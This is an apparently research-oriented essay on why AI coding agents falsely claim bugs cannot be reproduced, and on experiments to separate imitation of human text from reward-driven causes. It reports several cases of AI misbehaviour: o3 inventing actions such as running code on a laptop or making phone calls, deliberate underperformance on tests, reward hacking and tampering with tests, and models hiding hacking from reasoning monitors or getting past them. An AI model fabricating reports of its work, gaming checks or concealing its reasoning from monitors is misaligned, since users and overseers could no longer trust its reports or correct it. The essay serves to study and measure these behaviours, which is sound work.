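The joint part is large even though the reward in this example does the same thing to both models, which is to triple the odds of a dismissal (its probability divided by the probability of anything else). Tripling the odds adds very little to 1% and a lot to 10%. There is a theoretical reason to expect rewards to work by multiplication. Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a strength β. In the ideal case, if a dismissal always earns g more than the alternatives, training ends with

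odds after = odds before × e^(g/β)

If β is 0.1, an extra reward of 0.11 triples the odds. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved some answers in the losing formats, as this formula suggests. But their less accurate format sometimes won, which shouldn't happen in the ideal case, so the formula is only a rough guide to real training.

The joint part can also be negative, if either influence alone produces most of the effect. Suppose the rate is 1% with neither, 20% with only the text, 20% with only the reward, and 25% with both. Removing the text or changing the reward lowers the rate by only 5 points, but doing both lowers it by 24. A developer who tried each change separately might wrongly conclude that neither influence mattered much.

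It also matters what a developer changes the reward to. Skipping reinforcement learning would be a poor comparison, because it can change a model even when the reward is uninformative. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. The review treats the cause as an open question. One explanation is that a common safeguard, which limits the size of each update, amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Another is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's problems.

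*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows more directly that earlier training matters. Two checkpoints of OLMo 2 trained on exactly the same rollouts with the same random rewards still turned out differently. A habit of dismissing bugs might therefore grow during reinforcement learning in one model and not in another, even if the reward neither favours nor penalises it. To isolate the effect of a reward feature that favours dismissals, a developer should keep the tasks, the amount of training and the rest of the reward the same.

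The training text needs equal care, because earlier models may have written some of it. If a developer removed every dismissal from the training data and the dismissal rate fell, part of the fall could come from removing examples written by a model whose reward had favoured dismissing bugs. It would then be wrong to attribute the whole fall to imitation of people. It would be better to remove the human comments and the model-written examples separately.

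Nobody seems to have measured any of the four rates of false dismissal while holding the rest of the training fixed. A crossed experiment, which trains all four versions of the model, would measure them. Gandhi and colleagues came closest when they trained two copies of Llama on different text with the same reward, but they studied checking and backtracking rather than false dismissals.

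## What an agent's wording, context and reasoning can reveal

Few people outside the large companies could train four versions of a coding agent, but anyone can read an agent's replies and change its prompts. Some developers also show the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 2025, people who looked at the same replies from one of OpenAI's models came to opposite conclusions about why it made things up.

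### What o3 claimed to have done

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. According to the system card, OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

Transluce, a research lab that tested o3 before its release, found that the model often falsely reported taking actions for the user. In one case it wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer, but it had no laptop and, in these tests, no tool for running code. When the testers questioned such claims, it often produced more invented details to support them. After the release, a user looking for oatmeal got an answer citing several phone calls that o3 had supposedly made to a café within eight seconds.

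Transluce suggested that some of the causes are common to all language models, such as guessing learned from text prediction, reward hacking and a tendency to please the user. It also suggested two that are specific to reasoning models. If training rewards only correct answers, a model gets no credit for admitting that it can't do something. And the model no longer has access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asks how it got a number, it has to make up a plausible account.

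That last cause could affect coding agents too. Some agent programs shorten long sessions by replacing the early steps with a summary. If the summary leaves out a failed reproduction attempt or garbles its result, the agent may misreport the attempt even if it has no learned habit of dismissing bugs. Anyone with the session logs could check whether false dismissals are more common after such a summary.

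### Improvised human text or a trained exploit

In an online discussion of o3's inventions, one commenter argued that many of them weren't lies in the usual sense. o3 had told the commenter that it spent "a weekend" reading some documents, which it had actually read in 36 seconds. Nobody would believe that, and o3 had nothing to gain if somebody did. But a person given the same documents could have said it truthfully. The commenter concluded that o3 was improvising a human character from limited information and filling in the gaps, as base models do. The laptop and the phone calls were less clear cases, because o3 might have gained something if the user had believed them.

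Another commenter replied that a model would make exactly these claims, including the one about the weekend, if it had learned to exploit language-model graders. The commenter added that o3 also cheated openly on programming tasks, and even labelled one approach in its code as the cheating way. Outside evaluators needed a lot of time to find such cases, so OpenAI could easily have missed them during training.

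The reply shows that a reward could have produced the weekend claim, but not that any grader rewarded such a claim. Cheating on programming tasks is good evidence that o3 had learned to exploit rewards, but only weak evidence of where the weekend claim came from.

The first argument also has a gap. It is about whether the claim would help o3 with the user, but training depends on the grader's score. OpenAI's goblins didn't help the model in conversation either, and the best evidence indicates that a reward for a playful style spread them. A claim that is useless now may have scored well in training, perhaps because the grader gave higher scores to answers with concrete details.

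The two commenters also agreed more than they seemed to. The first suspected that o3 had received too little training as an assistant, or that heavy reinforcement learning had disrupted it. On that view, the invented weekend comes from human text, but reinforcement learning may have damaged whatever would normally keep it out of the answer.

### The same arguments applied to false dismissals

A false dismissal differs from the weekend claim on two of the three features that mattered to the first commenter. It is believable, since many reports really are out of date, and it ends the task early, which could benefit the model. It shares the third feature, because a maintainer could write the same sentence in good faith. The commenter's argument therefore gives no reason to treat an ordinary false dismissal as improvised human text. It doesn't point to a training reward either, because saving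 work benefits a model only if its training penalized work, for example through a length penalty on failed attempts.

The second commenter's argument applies only if a model or a person scored the agent's reports. If sound hidden tests decided the whole reward, a misleading report could not have raised it.

Some false dismissals may include details that point to imitated human text. Suppose an agent writes, "I tried this on both of my laptops and the export was fine." The agent has no laptops, and the sentence resembles the comment by the Firefox developer who measured memory use on two laptops. Such a detail suggests imitation more strongly than "I could not reproduce this" does, because the shorter sentence is the normal way to report that a bug did not appear.

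A grader might still have rewarded the mention of the laptops because it made the report sound thorough. Researchers with access to the grader, or to a similar model, can check this without retraining anything by having it score pairs of reports that differ only in the invented detail. If the detail doesn't raise the score, a reward for it is an unlikely explanation. If it does, both imitated human text and training rewards remain possible causes.

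### The winter-break test

A model's resemblance to people can mislead even when someone runs an experiment. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, had become lazy and was leaving code unfinished. Some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by giving the model the same programming task many times and changing only the date in its instructions. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with a date in May and 4,086 with a date in December, about 5% fewer. Lynch collected 477 answers for each month and reported a p-value below 0.0000003, so chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. But when Ian Arawjo, a researcher, tried to replicate the result, he found no statistically significant difference.

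The failed replication does not refute the original. Lynch's figures imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and a replication would need roughly 140 answers per month to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller replication could easily miss a real effect.

Even a solid effect would not have shown that the model was imitating people, because Lynch compared only two months and any change in a prompt can slightly alter the length of answers. Nobody had shown that people write shorter code in December either. A better test would have first measured the monthly pattern in human text, then checked whether the model's answers followed it through all twelve months, including any dip in the summer holidays.

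If an agent wrongly dismisses more bugs when the prompt is dated 24 December, that is weak evidence that it is imitating human text. The evidence would be stronger if the agent's dismissals rose and fell with those of the maintainers in its training text, in a pattern that researchers had written down beforehand.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

An agent's written reasoning can hint at why it said a bug could not be reproduced, but it is not a reliable record of the cause. For example, the phrase "maintainers usually close reports like this" suggests that the agent is imitating human text, and "the grader will probably accept this" suggests that training rewards shaped the answer.

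Sometimes the model writes reasons to fit an answer it would have given anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often this happens by asking models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers through those arguments. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Haiku 3.5, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Sonnet 3.7 with thinking. These low rates are encouraging, but the questions have little in common with an hour of debugging.

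The problem seems worse for habits that a reward has taught. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a small experiment that used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model simple biases in judging loan applications, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. A coding agent could similarly learn to dismiss the kinds of bug it seldom fixes and give a technical reason every time.

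Training can also remove the revealing words from a model's reasoning while the behaviour continues. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

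Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Counting hacking terms would have suggested that the problem had more than halved, even though unmentioned hacks had quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall.

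Google says that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, in a passage that the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes. But good intentions may not be enough. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such accident. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

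This can happen even if the developer doesn't train on the reasoning itself. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models that were trained on simple tasks and penalised for admitting a certain kind of cheating in their final answers. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. If a developer penalised final reports that admit to giving up, the agent could also stop admitting it in its reasoning.

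Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models tend to do this better than OpenAI's. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often get past monitors that read its reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. That suggests reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. Deciding to dismiss a bug takes very little reasoning, so an agent could leave that reasoning out with almost no loss in performance.

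### What a remark about the grader would show

Even sincere reasoning about a grader would not show what caused a false dismissal. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how tasks are graded or overseen during parts of their reinforcement learning, across different settings that included games. An agent may therefore mention the grader on all kinds of tasks, whether or not a reward ever favoured dismissing bugs. Researchers should compare how often agents mention the grader before false dismissals and before other replies to the same bug reports.

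As an invented example, suppose an agent mentions the grader before 30% of its false dismissals if a reward caused them, and before 10% if imitation did. A remark then triples the odds in favour of the reward explanation, while the absence of one lowers them by only about a fifth (0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78). Now suppose training has made such remarks 61% less frequent in the reward case, as in Google's run. The 30% falls to 11.7%, and a remark raises the odds by only 17%.

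Written reasoning is more useful for ruling out honest error. If an agent writes "the script exports 999 rows, so the bug is still there" and then tells the user that it could not reproduce the bug, a misleading check does not explain the false report. The command output can confirm that the check showed the bug.

Other cases are harder to judge. An earlier OpenAI model, o1, once gave a user made-up web links after writing in its reasoning that it couldn't open web pages. Some readers took this as deliberate deception. Others pointed out that a model can reproduce real addresses from memory without opening them, so it may not have been deliberately giving false ones. Similarly, an agent that writes "I can't run the program here" and then dismisses a bug has claimed more than it checked, but this may be an honest mistake based on reading the code.

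### Three changes to the prompt

Experiments with prompts avoid some of these problems because they measure what the agent does. FixedBench showed that a sentence of permission in the prompt can change how often agents leave code alone, so every version of a test should give the agent the same instructions about when it may stop. The three tests in the table all use bugs known to be present and count only dismissals for which the agent lacked adequate grounds.

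| Change to the prompt | Imitation predicts | Reward predicts | Would fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay out the same report as a tracker discussion or as a training exercise | More false dismissals in the discussion | More in the exercise | A similar rise in both, compared with a plain request |
| Make the fix harder but keep the report and the failure the same | Little change | More on bugs the agent rarely fixes | A small rise on every kind of harder bug |
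| Have the agent run a test and see it fail | Almost none after the failure | Some remain on bugs the agent rarely fixes | Almost none on any bug |

**Tracker-like wording.** Developers often build reinforcement learning tasks from real GitHub issues, so an agent that treats a tracker issue differently from a plain request could be reacting to its resemblance to either human discussions or training tasks. To distinguish these explanations, a test can present the same issue as part of a discussion and as a training exercise. The discussion version would have an issue number, usernames, labels and a date. The exercise version would have the path to a copy of the project and any standard instructions the developer used in training. Outsiders can copy those instructions only for models whose developers have published them.

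The versions must contain the same facts. A comment such as "I'm seeing this too" would make the discussion look more realistic, but it is also evidence that the bug exists. A real issue number might lead the agent to the fix in the project's history.

Behaviour that increases during reinforcement learning can still depend heavily on the prompt, so a large effect of wording does not by itself count against the reward explanation. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested models on a task in which a hint revealed that an odd number would score better. The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models followed the hint, but a version from late in reinforcement learning followed it more often than an earlier version or the released o3, whatever the wording. Only the difference between the discussion and the exercise is therefore very informative.

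**The effort a fix needs.** Researchers could make three versions of the spreadsheet library that all lose the last of 1,000 rows. The first would need one obvious line changed, the second an easy but tedious fix, such as the same small correction in 40 files, and the third a short but obscure fix. They would first tell the agent that the bug is confirmed and have it try to repair each version many times, to measure how often it succeeds.

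The tedious version matters because effort and difficulty affect the reward differently. Suppose the hidden tests are sound, a fix gets a reward of 1, and a long attempt gets a penalty of 0.1. If long attempts fix the tedious bug 90% of the time and the obscure one 2% of the time, the average reward for trying is 0.8 for the tedious bug and −0.08 for the obscure one. A quick dismissal gets 0, so dismissing gives a higher average reward for the obscure bug but not for the tedious one. The penalty would have to exceed 0.9 before dismissing the tedious bug gave a higher average reward than trying to fix it.

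Developers sometimes label bugs non-reproducible because they consider them unimportant, and perhaps they do the same when a repair would be tedious. An agent that had picked up this habit might dismiss the tedious bug as readily as the obscure one. That would be modest evidence for imitation, while dismissing only the obscure bug would favour the reward explanation. If the dismissals are honest errors, they should be equally common for all three bugs, because the failure is equally easy to trigger in each, unless a session runs so long that the agent loses track of its own result, which the logs would show.

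When a user pastes in the output of a failing test, a maintainer can still reply that the code works on their own machine, but not after watching the test fail there. If agents are imitating such replies, pasted output should make false dismissals somewhat less common, and a failure in the agent's own session should nearly eliminate them.

We would expect almost the same result if the agent were making honest errors, or if its training rewards came from a careful judge that read its command records, because a failing test makes a false dismissal easy to catch. So if the dismissals disappear, we learn very little about their cause.

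We learn more if agents still deny the bug after seeing a test fail. An agent might call the failing test unrelated, as the agents in FeatureArc usually did, or blame the environment. Developers do this too, so the excuse alone fits both explanations. But if the agent accepts the failing test when the repair takes one line and explains the same test away when the repair is obscure, imitation and honest error don't easily account for the difference. Combining a hard repair with a failure the agent has seen for itself is probably the most informative check available without retraining.

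### Choosing the tests in advance

People can disagree about such results, as they did over another of o3's behaviours. In some experiments, o3 deliberately did badly on a test after reading documents about how its score would affect its deployment. Some researchers suspected it had misunderstood what the user wanted. They made small changes to clarify this, such as replacing the section on consequences with a changelog, and the bad performance disappeared. A critic objected that one can probably always find some change that removes a behaviour and then claim the model was confused. The researchers answered that their changes targeted one specific cause, and that they had ruled out simply telling the model not to underperform.

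Researchers studying false dismissals could avoid much of this argument by publishing their prompts and predictions before running anything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false dismissals from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 runs of each version. They would need more if they repeated the same few bugs, because one odd bug could then account for most of the difference.

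## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and RL-trained checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints can show more directly when in training an agent began to falsely dismiss bugs. Changing a finished agent's prompt can show what triggers the dismissals, but not when the habit arose. If a base model already dismisses real bugs as often as the finished agent does, reinforcement learning didn't need to teach the habit. If the habit is absent until reinforcement learning, text prediction alone didn't produce it. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for false dismissals, and the closest published one is about reward hacking.

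### DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The agents could complete each job honestly or take shortcuts. The prompt did not mention oversight. Fixed rules flagged shortcuts using logs of the agent's commands and file accesses. A manual check of 100 runs found that the rules had wrongly flagged three and missed none.

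DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in all four task families. DeepSeek trained both models from the same base model, so the difference must come from later training. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on instruction tuning and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

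But V3 was also trained with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a stage that used GRPO, with fixed rules and test cases to score mathematics and code, and a learned reward model for questions without a single right answer. Many of the reasoning examples in V3's instruction tuning also came from models that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. Both recipes therefore include rewards, and the difference between V3's low rate and R1-Zero's high rate may come as much from the examples and reward model that R1-Zero never had as from R1-Zero's own rewards. Thaman acknowledges part of this and calls the comparison observational.

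There is also no result for the base model, so the two published rates don't show whether reinforcement learning created R1-Zero's tendency to take shortcuts. It may have created the behavior in a base model that never took shortcuts, or the base model may already have taken them 14% of the time, in which case R1-Zero retained the behavior and V3's training removed it.

The samples are small. Each model attempted 40 separate six-step jobs and 35 chains of linked jobs. Thaman counts each step and each chain once, which gives about 275 observations, but steps within the same job are not independent. The published confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow, though a gap of 13 points would very likely remain statistically significant.

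The benchmark also does not measure false dismissals. It measures shortcuts, which can earn a high score without the work, whereas a false dismissal usually scores nothing when hidden tests decide the result. Training could therefore make a model more likely to take shortcuts and less likely to dismiss bugs falsely. Knowing that a model had reinforcement learning is not enough to predict even the shortcuts that Thaman measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included reinforcement learning among other methods, took none on the standard tasks.

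*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to a before-and-after test. It compares four pairs of open models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. The second model in each pair did this 32% to 170% more often. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

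The smallest increase, 32%, came from the cleanest comparison, between two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The earlier checkpoint had finished instruction tuning, and the later one had also been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so the increase can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The DeepSeek comparison is less clean than the paper implies. The paper describes R1 as trained from V3, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 started from the same base model as V3.

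One of the eight settings somewhat resembles false dismissal, because it tests whether the model reports a problem honestly. The agent has a list of tasks, one of which has an empty description, and can either say so or invent an answer. The researchers had to leave Olmo out of this setting because Olmo 3 Think had no training in tool use.

### Traits that researchers have followed through every stage

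Comparing only two checkpoints can miss large changes between them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think on the same 76 tasks. The share of answers with reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour was 25.0% after instruction tuning, peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8%.

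The researchers would have concluded that later training steadily reduced the behaviour if they had tested only the first and last of these checkpoints, and that it increased the behaviour if they had stopped at step 200. False dismissals could also rise and then fall, since a reward may favour dismissing a bug only until the agent learns to fix it.

The peak may be unreliable, because it is the highest of 13 noisy measurements taken during reinforcement learning, and the checkpoints on either side are at 34.2% and 38.2%. At step 200, a second judging model also agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers, which is little better than chance. The evidence for a plateau looks solid. Eight of the nine checkpoints up to step 450 lie between 34% and 41%, and the rate falls after that.

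That plateau began before reinforcement learning, since the checkpoint from the end of preference tuning was already at 38.2%. So most of the rise came from preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A study that skipped this checkpoint would have wrongly attributed the rise to the reward used in reinforcement learning. The final fall is better supported. Between instruction tuning and the last checkpoint, the behaviour disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on only 3. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

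Other traits have followed other courses. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, counted how often four checkpoints of Olmo 3 gave any sign in their output of knowing that they were being tested:

| Model size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-tuned | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

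The small model changed mainly during instruction tuning, while the large one also changed noticeably during reinforcement learning. But a simple classifier could already tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the base models' internal activity. A base model that hardly ever shows a behaviour may therefore still have what it needs to produce it.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measured how models choose between risky options and found no systematic change in Olmo 3 from either preference tuning or reinforcement learning. So there is no general rule for predicting how the rate of false dismissals changes between checkpoints, and it still has to be measured.

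### Which models would do

The comparison needs a model family whose developers have published the base model and a checkpoint from the end of each later training stage. Published training data also helps, because anyone can then count the examples in which someone dismisses a bug as not reproducible.

Olmo 3 is the obvious place to start, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints for every stage of training, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 checkpoints at 7 billion parameters, a base model and 12 trained from it. Three of the 12 belong to the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Instruct line best suits tests on bug reports,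 because its instruction tuning included examples of calling tools.

OLMo 2, the previous generation, also has four public checkpoints at 7 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* names Marin and Apertus as other projects that share data from different stages of training, but a researcher would have to check which later stages each project has released.

*CWM* (2025) describes a model that, unlike those above, is primarily a coding agent. Meta trained this 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real projects, and released checkpoints from before instruction tuning, after it, and after reinforcement learning. It is the closest of these models to the agents people use, but its earliest public checkpoint has a serious drawback as a base model because it was already trained on millions of agent sessions.

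Using both families would be sensible. Olmo 3 makes it easier to see what a model learns from ordinary text, and Meta's model shows what happens to an agent that learns to repair software.

### Freezing the transcript

A base model can't reliably run an agent session, so the simplest design, giving every checkpoint the same bugs to work on, would mostly show that the base model can't use the tools. It may write the user's next message or invent a command's output instead of waiting for the real one. Base models do much worse than instruction-tuned ones even in ordinary chat. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports average scores on three chat tests for base models put into a conversation template without further training. Llama-3.1-8B scored −28.4, against 10.1 for the instruction-tuned version. (Scores on one of the tests can be negative.)

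Researchers can compare checkpoints by giving each one the same partial transcript. They record an agent session on a bug known to be present and cut it off just before the final verdict. They then measure how likely each checkpoint is to continue the transcript by saying the bug cannot be reproduced.

For the missing-row bug, the transcript might contain the user's report, a list of the project's files, the export code, and a run of the existing tests, which pass but never export more than ten rows. It ends with a neutral opening such as "Conclusion: the reported bug", which can be completed as a confirmation ("is still present"), a dismissal ("no longer occurs") or an undecided answer ("needs a further check").

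The researcher can read off the probabilities of such phrases instead of waiting to see what the checkpoint happens to write. Let D be the total probability of the dismissing phrases on a fixed list, C that of the confirming phrases and U that of the undecided ones. Then

share of dismissals = D / (D + C + U)

Suppose a base model gives D = 0.003, C = 0.012 and U = 0.005. Its share of dismissals is 0.003 / 0.020, or 15%. But the three kinds of phrase together have only a 2% chance of coming next. The researcher should report this figure too, and should sample a few dozen endings from each checkpoint and classify them. Otherwise, a checkpoint could seem to stop dismissing bugs when it had only switched to a phrase that wasn't on the list. The listed phrases should also be about equally long, because longer phrases tend to get lower probabilities.

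Each bug needs several versions of the transcript:

- **No adequate check.** The agent has read the code and run tests that don't cover the reported condition. A dismissal here has no adequate grounds.
- **The bug occurs.** The transcript is the same except for one more command, which exports 1,000 rows and prints 999. A dismissal now contradicts what is on the page.
- **A misleading check.** The command counts 1,000 lines in the file, but one of them is the header. A dismissal here is an honest error.
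- **A real fix.** The program is correct and a proper test passes, so "no longer occurs" is the right answer. Without this version, a checkpoint that never dismissed anything would look perfect.

The transcripts should come from several agents unrelated to the model family being tested, because an RL-trained checkpoint may continue a transcript differently when it resembles the checkpoint's own style of working. The researcher should also remove remarks like "this report looks stale", which make the checkpoint more likely to conclude that the bug cannot be reproduced.

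Comparing checkpoints on a frozen, finished transcript can't show whether training changed when the agent stops. A length penalty on failed attempts, for example, would train an agent to give up after a few commands. To detect this, the researcher can also cut the transcript right after the agent opens the export code, then compare the probability of a command that tests the reported condition with that of a final message. If reinforcement learning trained the agent to stop early, the effect should appear at this earlier cut even if the verdicts at the end don't change. The instruction-tuned and RL-trained checkpoints should also run complete sessions, since that is how people use them.

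### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounted for most false dismissals. "Amplification" means the model learned the habit from text and a reward made it more common. A "habit left untrained" also comes from text, but reinforcement learning never corrected it because it occurs on bugs the model never fixes. For every explanation except honest error, the first three columns of predictions refer to transcripts without an adequate check.

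| Explanation | Base | Instruction-tuned | RL-trained | When the transcript shows the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Well above zero, and higher if the text looks like a tracker discussion | Similar or lower | Similar or lower | Almost no dismissals at any stage |
| Reward | Low | Low | Higher, mainly on bugs the model rarely fixes | Some dismissals after reinforcement learning |
| Amplification | Moderate | Moderate | Much higher, in phrases the base model also uses | Few at first, perhaps more after reinforcement learning |
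| Habit left untrained | Moderate | Moderate | Unchanged on bugs the model never fixes, lower on others | Almost none |
| Honest error | High only after a misleading check | The same | The same, or lower as the model gets better at spotting bad checks | Almost none, if the model can read the output |

Imitation and a habit left untrained look alike in most of the table because both begin with human text. They differ in how the RL-trained checkpoint treats bugs of different difficulty. To see this difference, the researcher needs to measure how often the checkpoint can fix each bug, using separate runs in which it tries.

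The last column is harder to interpret for base models. Even with "999 rows" in its context, a base model may continue with "no longer occurs" because it uses the evidence poorly, regardless of what maintainers tend to write. *Represented but misread* found a similar problem with true and false statements that contained a negation. A simple classifier could detect from every model's internal activity whether a statement was true, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this information. Later training corrected the answers.

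Researchers could run the same check on frozen transcripts. If a classifier can detect from a base model's internal activity that the bug occurred, but the model still dismisses the bug, then the model has the information and doesn't use it in its answer. If dismissals then fell after instruction tuning, that would mean the model had learned to use the evidence, not that tuning had suppressed a habit copied from maintainers.

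### One result, two histories

Suppose the frozen transcripts without an adequate check gave the following shares of dismissals. The numbers are invented.

| Base | Instruction-tuned | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 18% |

The tripling of the false dismissal rate after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that this training caused the behavior. Instruction tuning may have nearly eliminated false dismissals, and the reward may then have taught the model, as a newly learned behavior, to dismiss bugs that it couldn't fix.

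But the RL-trained rate is also close to the base rate. Perhaps the model learned the habit from bug discussions, and instruction tuning suppressed it without removing it, by teaching the model to be thorough. Reinforcement learning may then have weakened the effect of instruction tuning, so that the habit returned without any reward for dismissing bugs. The three percentages fit this explanation equally well.

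It would help to check whether both models dismiss the same cases. With 200 transcripts, the base model would dismiss 30 and the RL-trained model 36. If the two sets were unrelated, about five cases would appear in both (200 × 15% × 18% = 5.4). An overlap of 25 would favour a return of the old habit, especially if the phrases matched too. It wouldn't be decisive, because a reward might favour dismissing the same vague or difficult reports that people dismiss. The researcher should therefore measure overlap among reports of similar clarity and difficulty.

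Checkpoints from partway through reinforcement learning would also be informative. If the training only weakens the effect of instruction tuning, the rate should climb back towards 15% and level off. A reward that favours dismissals could push it well past 15%.

Checkpoints like RL-Zero allow another test, because they never had instruction tuning that reinforcement learning could wear away. If reinforcement learning raised the rate from 15% to, say, 35% in such a branch, a return to the base model's behavior could not explain the increase. If the rate stayed near 15%, such a return would look more likely in the main line. The comparison requires both branches to use the same tasks and reward. Olmo 3's branches don't fully meet this condition, because each RL-Zero model has its own set of problems.

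The middle figure of 6% is also easy to misread. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on number puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the check. Six of eight models never learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained those six on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain tampering. The models still hardly ever tampered when reinforcement learning began, but some started doing so within 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80 to 90%.

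In those two models, the very high rate required both the reward and the bad examples, of which there were fewer than 200. Anyone with only the checkpoints would see the rate rise from near zero to very high and would credit the reward alone. A low rate after instruction tuning therefore doesn't prove that the text had no lasting effect.

In practice, a model can return to an earlier behavior and learn a new way of doing it at the same time. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small instruction-tuned models on programming problems and let them alter the tests that graded them. Both models often tried this in the first ten steps but mostly gained nothing. They then turned to solving the problems honestly, but earned little reward because the problems were hard. From about step 25, they went back to altering the tests, using a different method that worked. On easier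 problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never went back to altering the tests.

An old tendency returned in a new form because training now rewarded it. If false dismissals behaved like this, neither imitation nor reward alone would fully explain them. The better explanation would be that reward amplified a tendency the model already had. Seeing the pattern also required checking the models every few steps, and public checkpoints are usually much further apart. The first in Alparslan and colleagues' series is at step 50, by which time both of Wu and Tang's models had gone through the whole cycle.

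### How many cases it takes

To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 200 cases per checkpoint. The standard approximation is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 10% and 20%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196.

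For the invented result, 200 cases would be more than enough to distinguish 6% from 18%, which takes about 110. They would be far too few to distinguish the base model's 15% from the RL-trained model's 18%, which takes about 2,400. With 200 cases, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to +10 points. The researcher couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning had raised the rate above the base model's, which is one of the things that would distinguish a newly learned habit from the return of an old one.

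The formula assumes that each checkpoint gets its own cases. With frozen transcripts, every checkpoint can read the same cases, which usually reduces the number needed. Suppose dismissals rise from 10% to 20% between two checkpoints because 14% of cases change to a dismissal and 4% change away from one. About 140 cases are then enough, because the cases that both checkpoints treat alike add no noise. Measuring probabilities directly also removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. Khalifa and colleagues show how much sampling can matter. Their most affected model tampered in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely next word, and in 85.0% when it chose at random in proportion to the probabilities.

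The number of different bugs matters more than the number of transcripts. Twenty bugs with ten transcripts each make 200 cases, but a checkpoint that dismisses a bug in one transcript will tend to dismiss it in the others. If the correlation between transcripts of the same bug is 0.3, those 200 cases provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. Collecting 200 bugs and using one transcript of each version would be better.

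### What else changes between checkpoints

Later checkpoints are usually more capable, which can raise or lower the rate of false "cannot reproduce" reports. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models not yet trained with reinforcement learning sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to reach the point where they could exploit it. Similarly, a weak agent might run out of time before it gets far enough to dismiss a bug. Starting every checkpoint from the same frozen transcript removes most of this problem.

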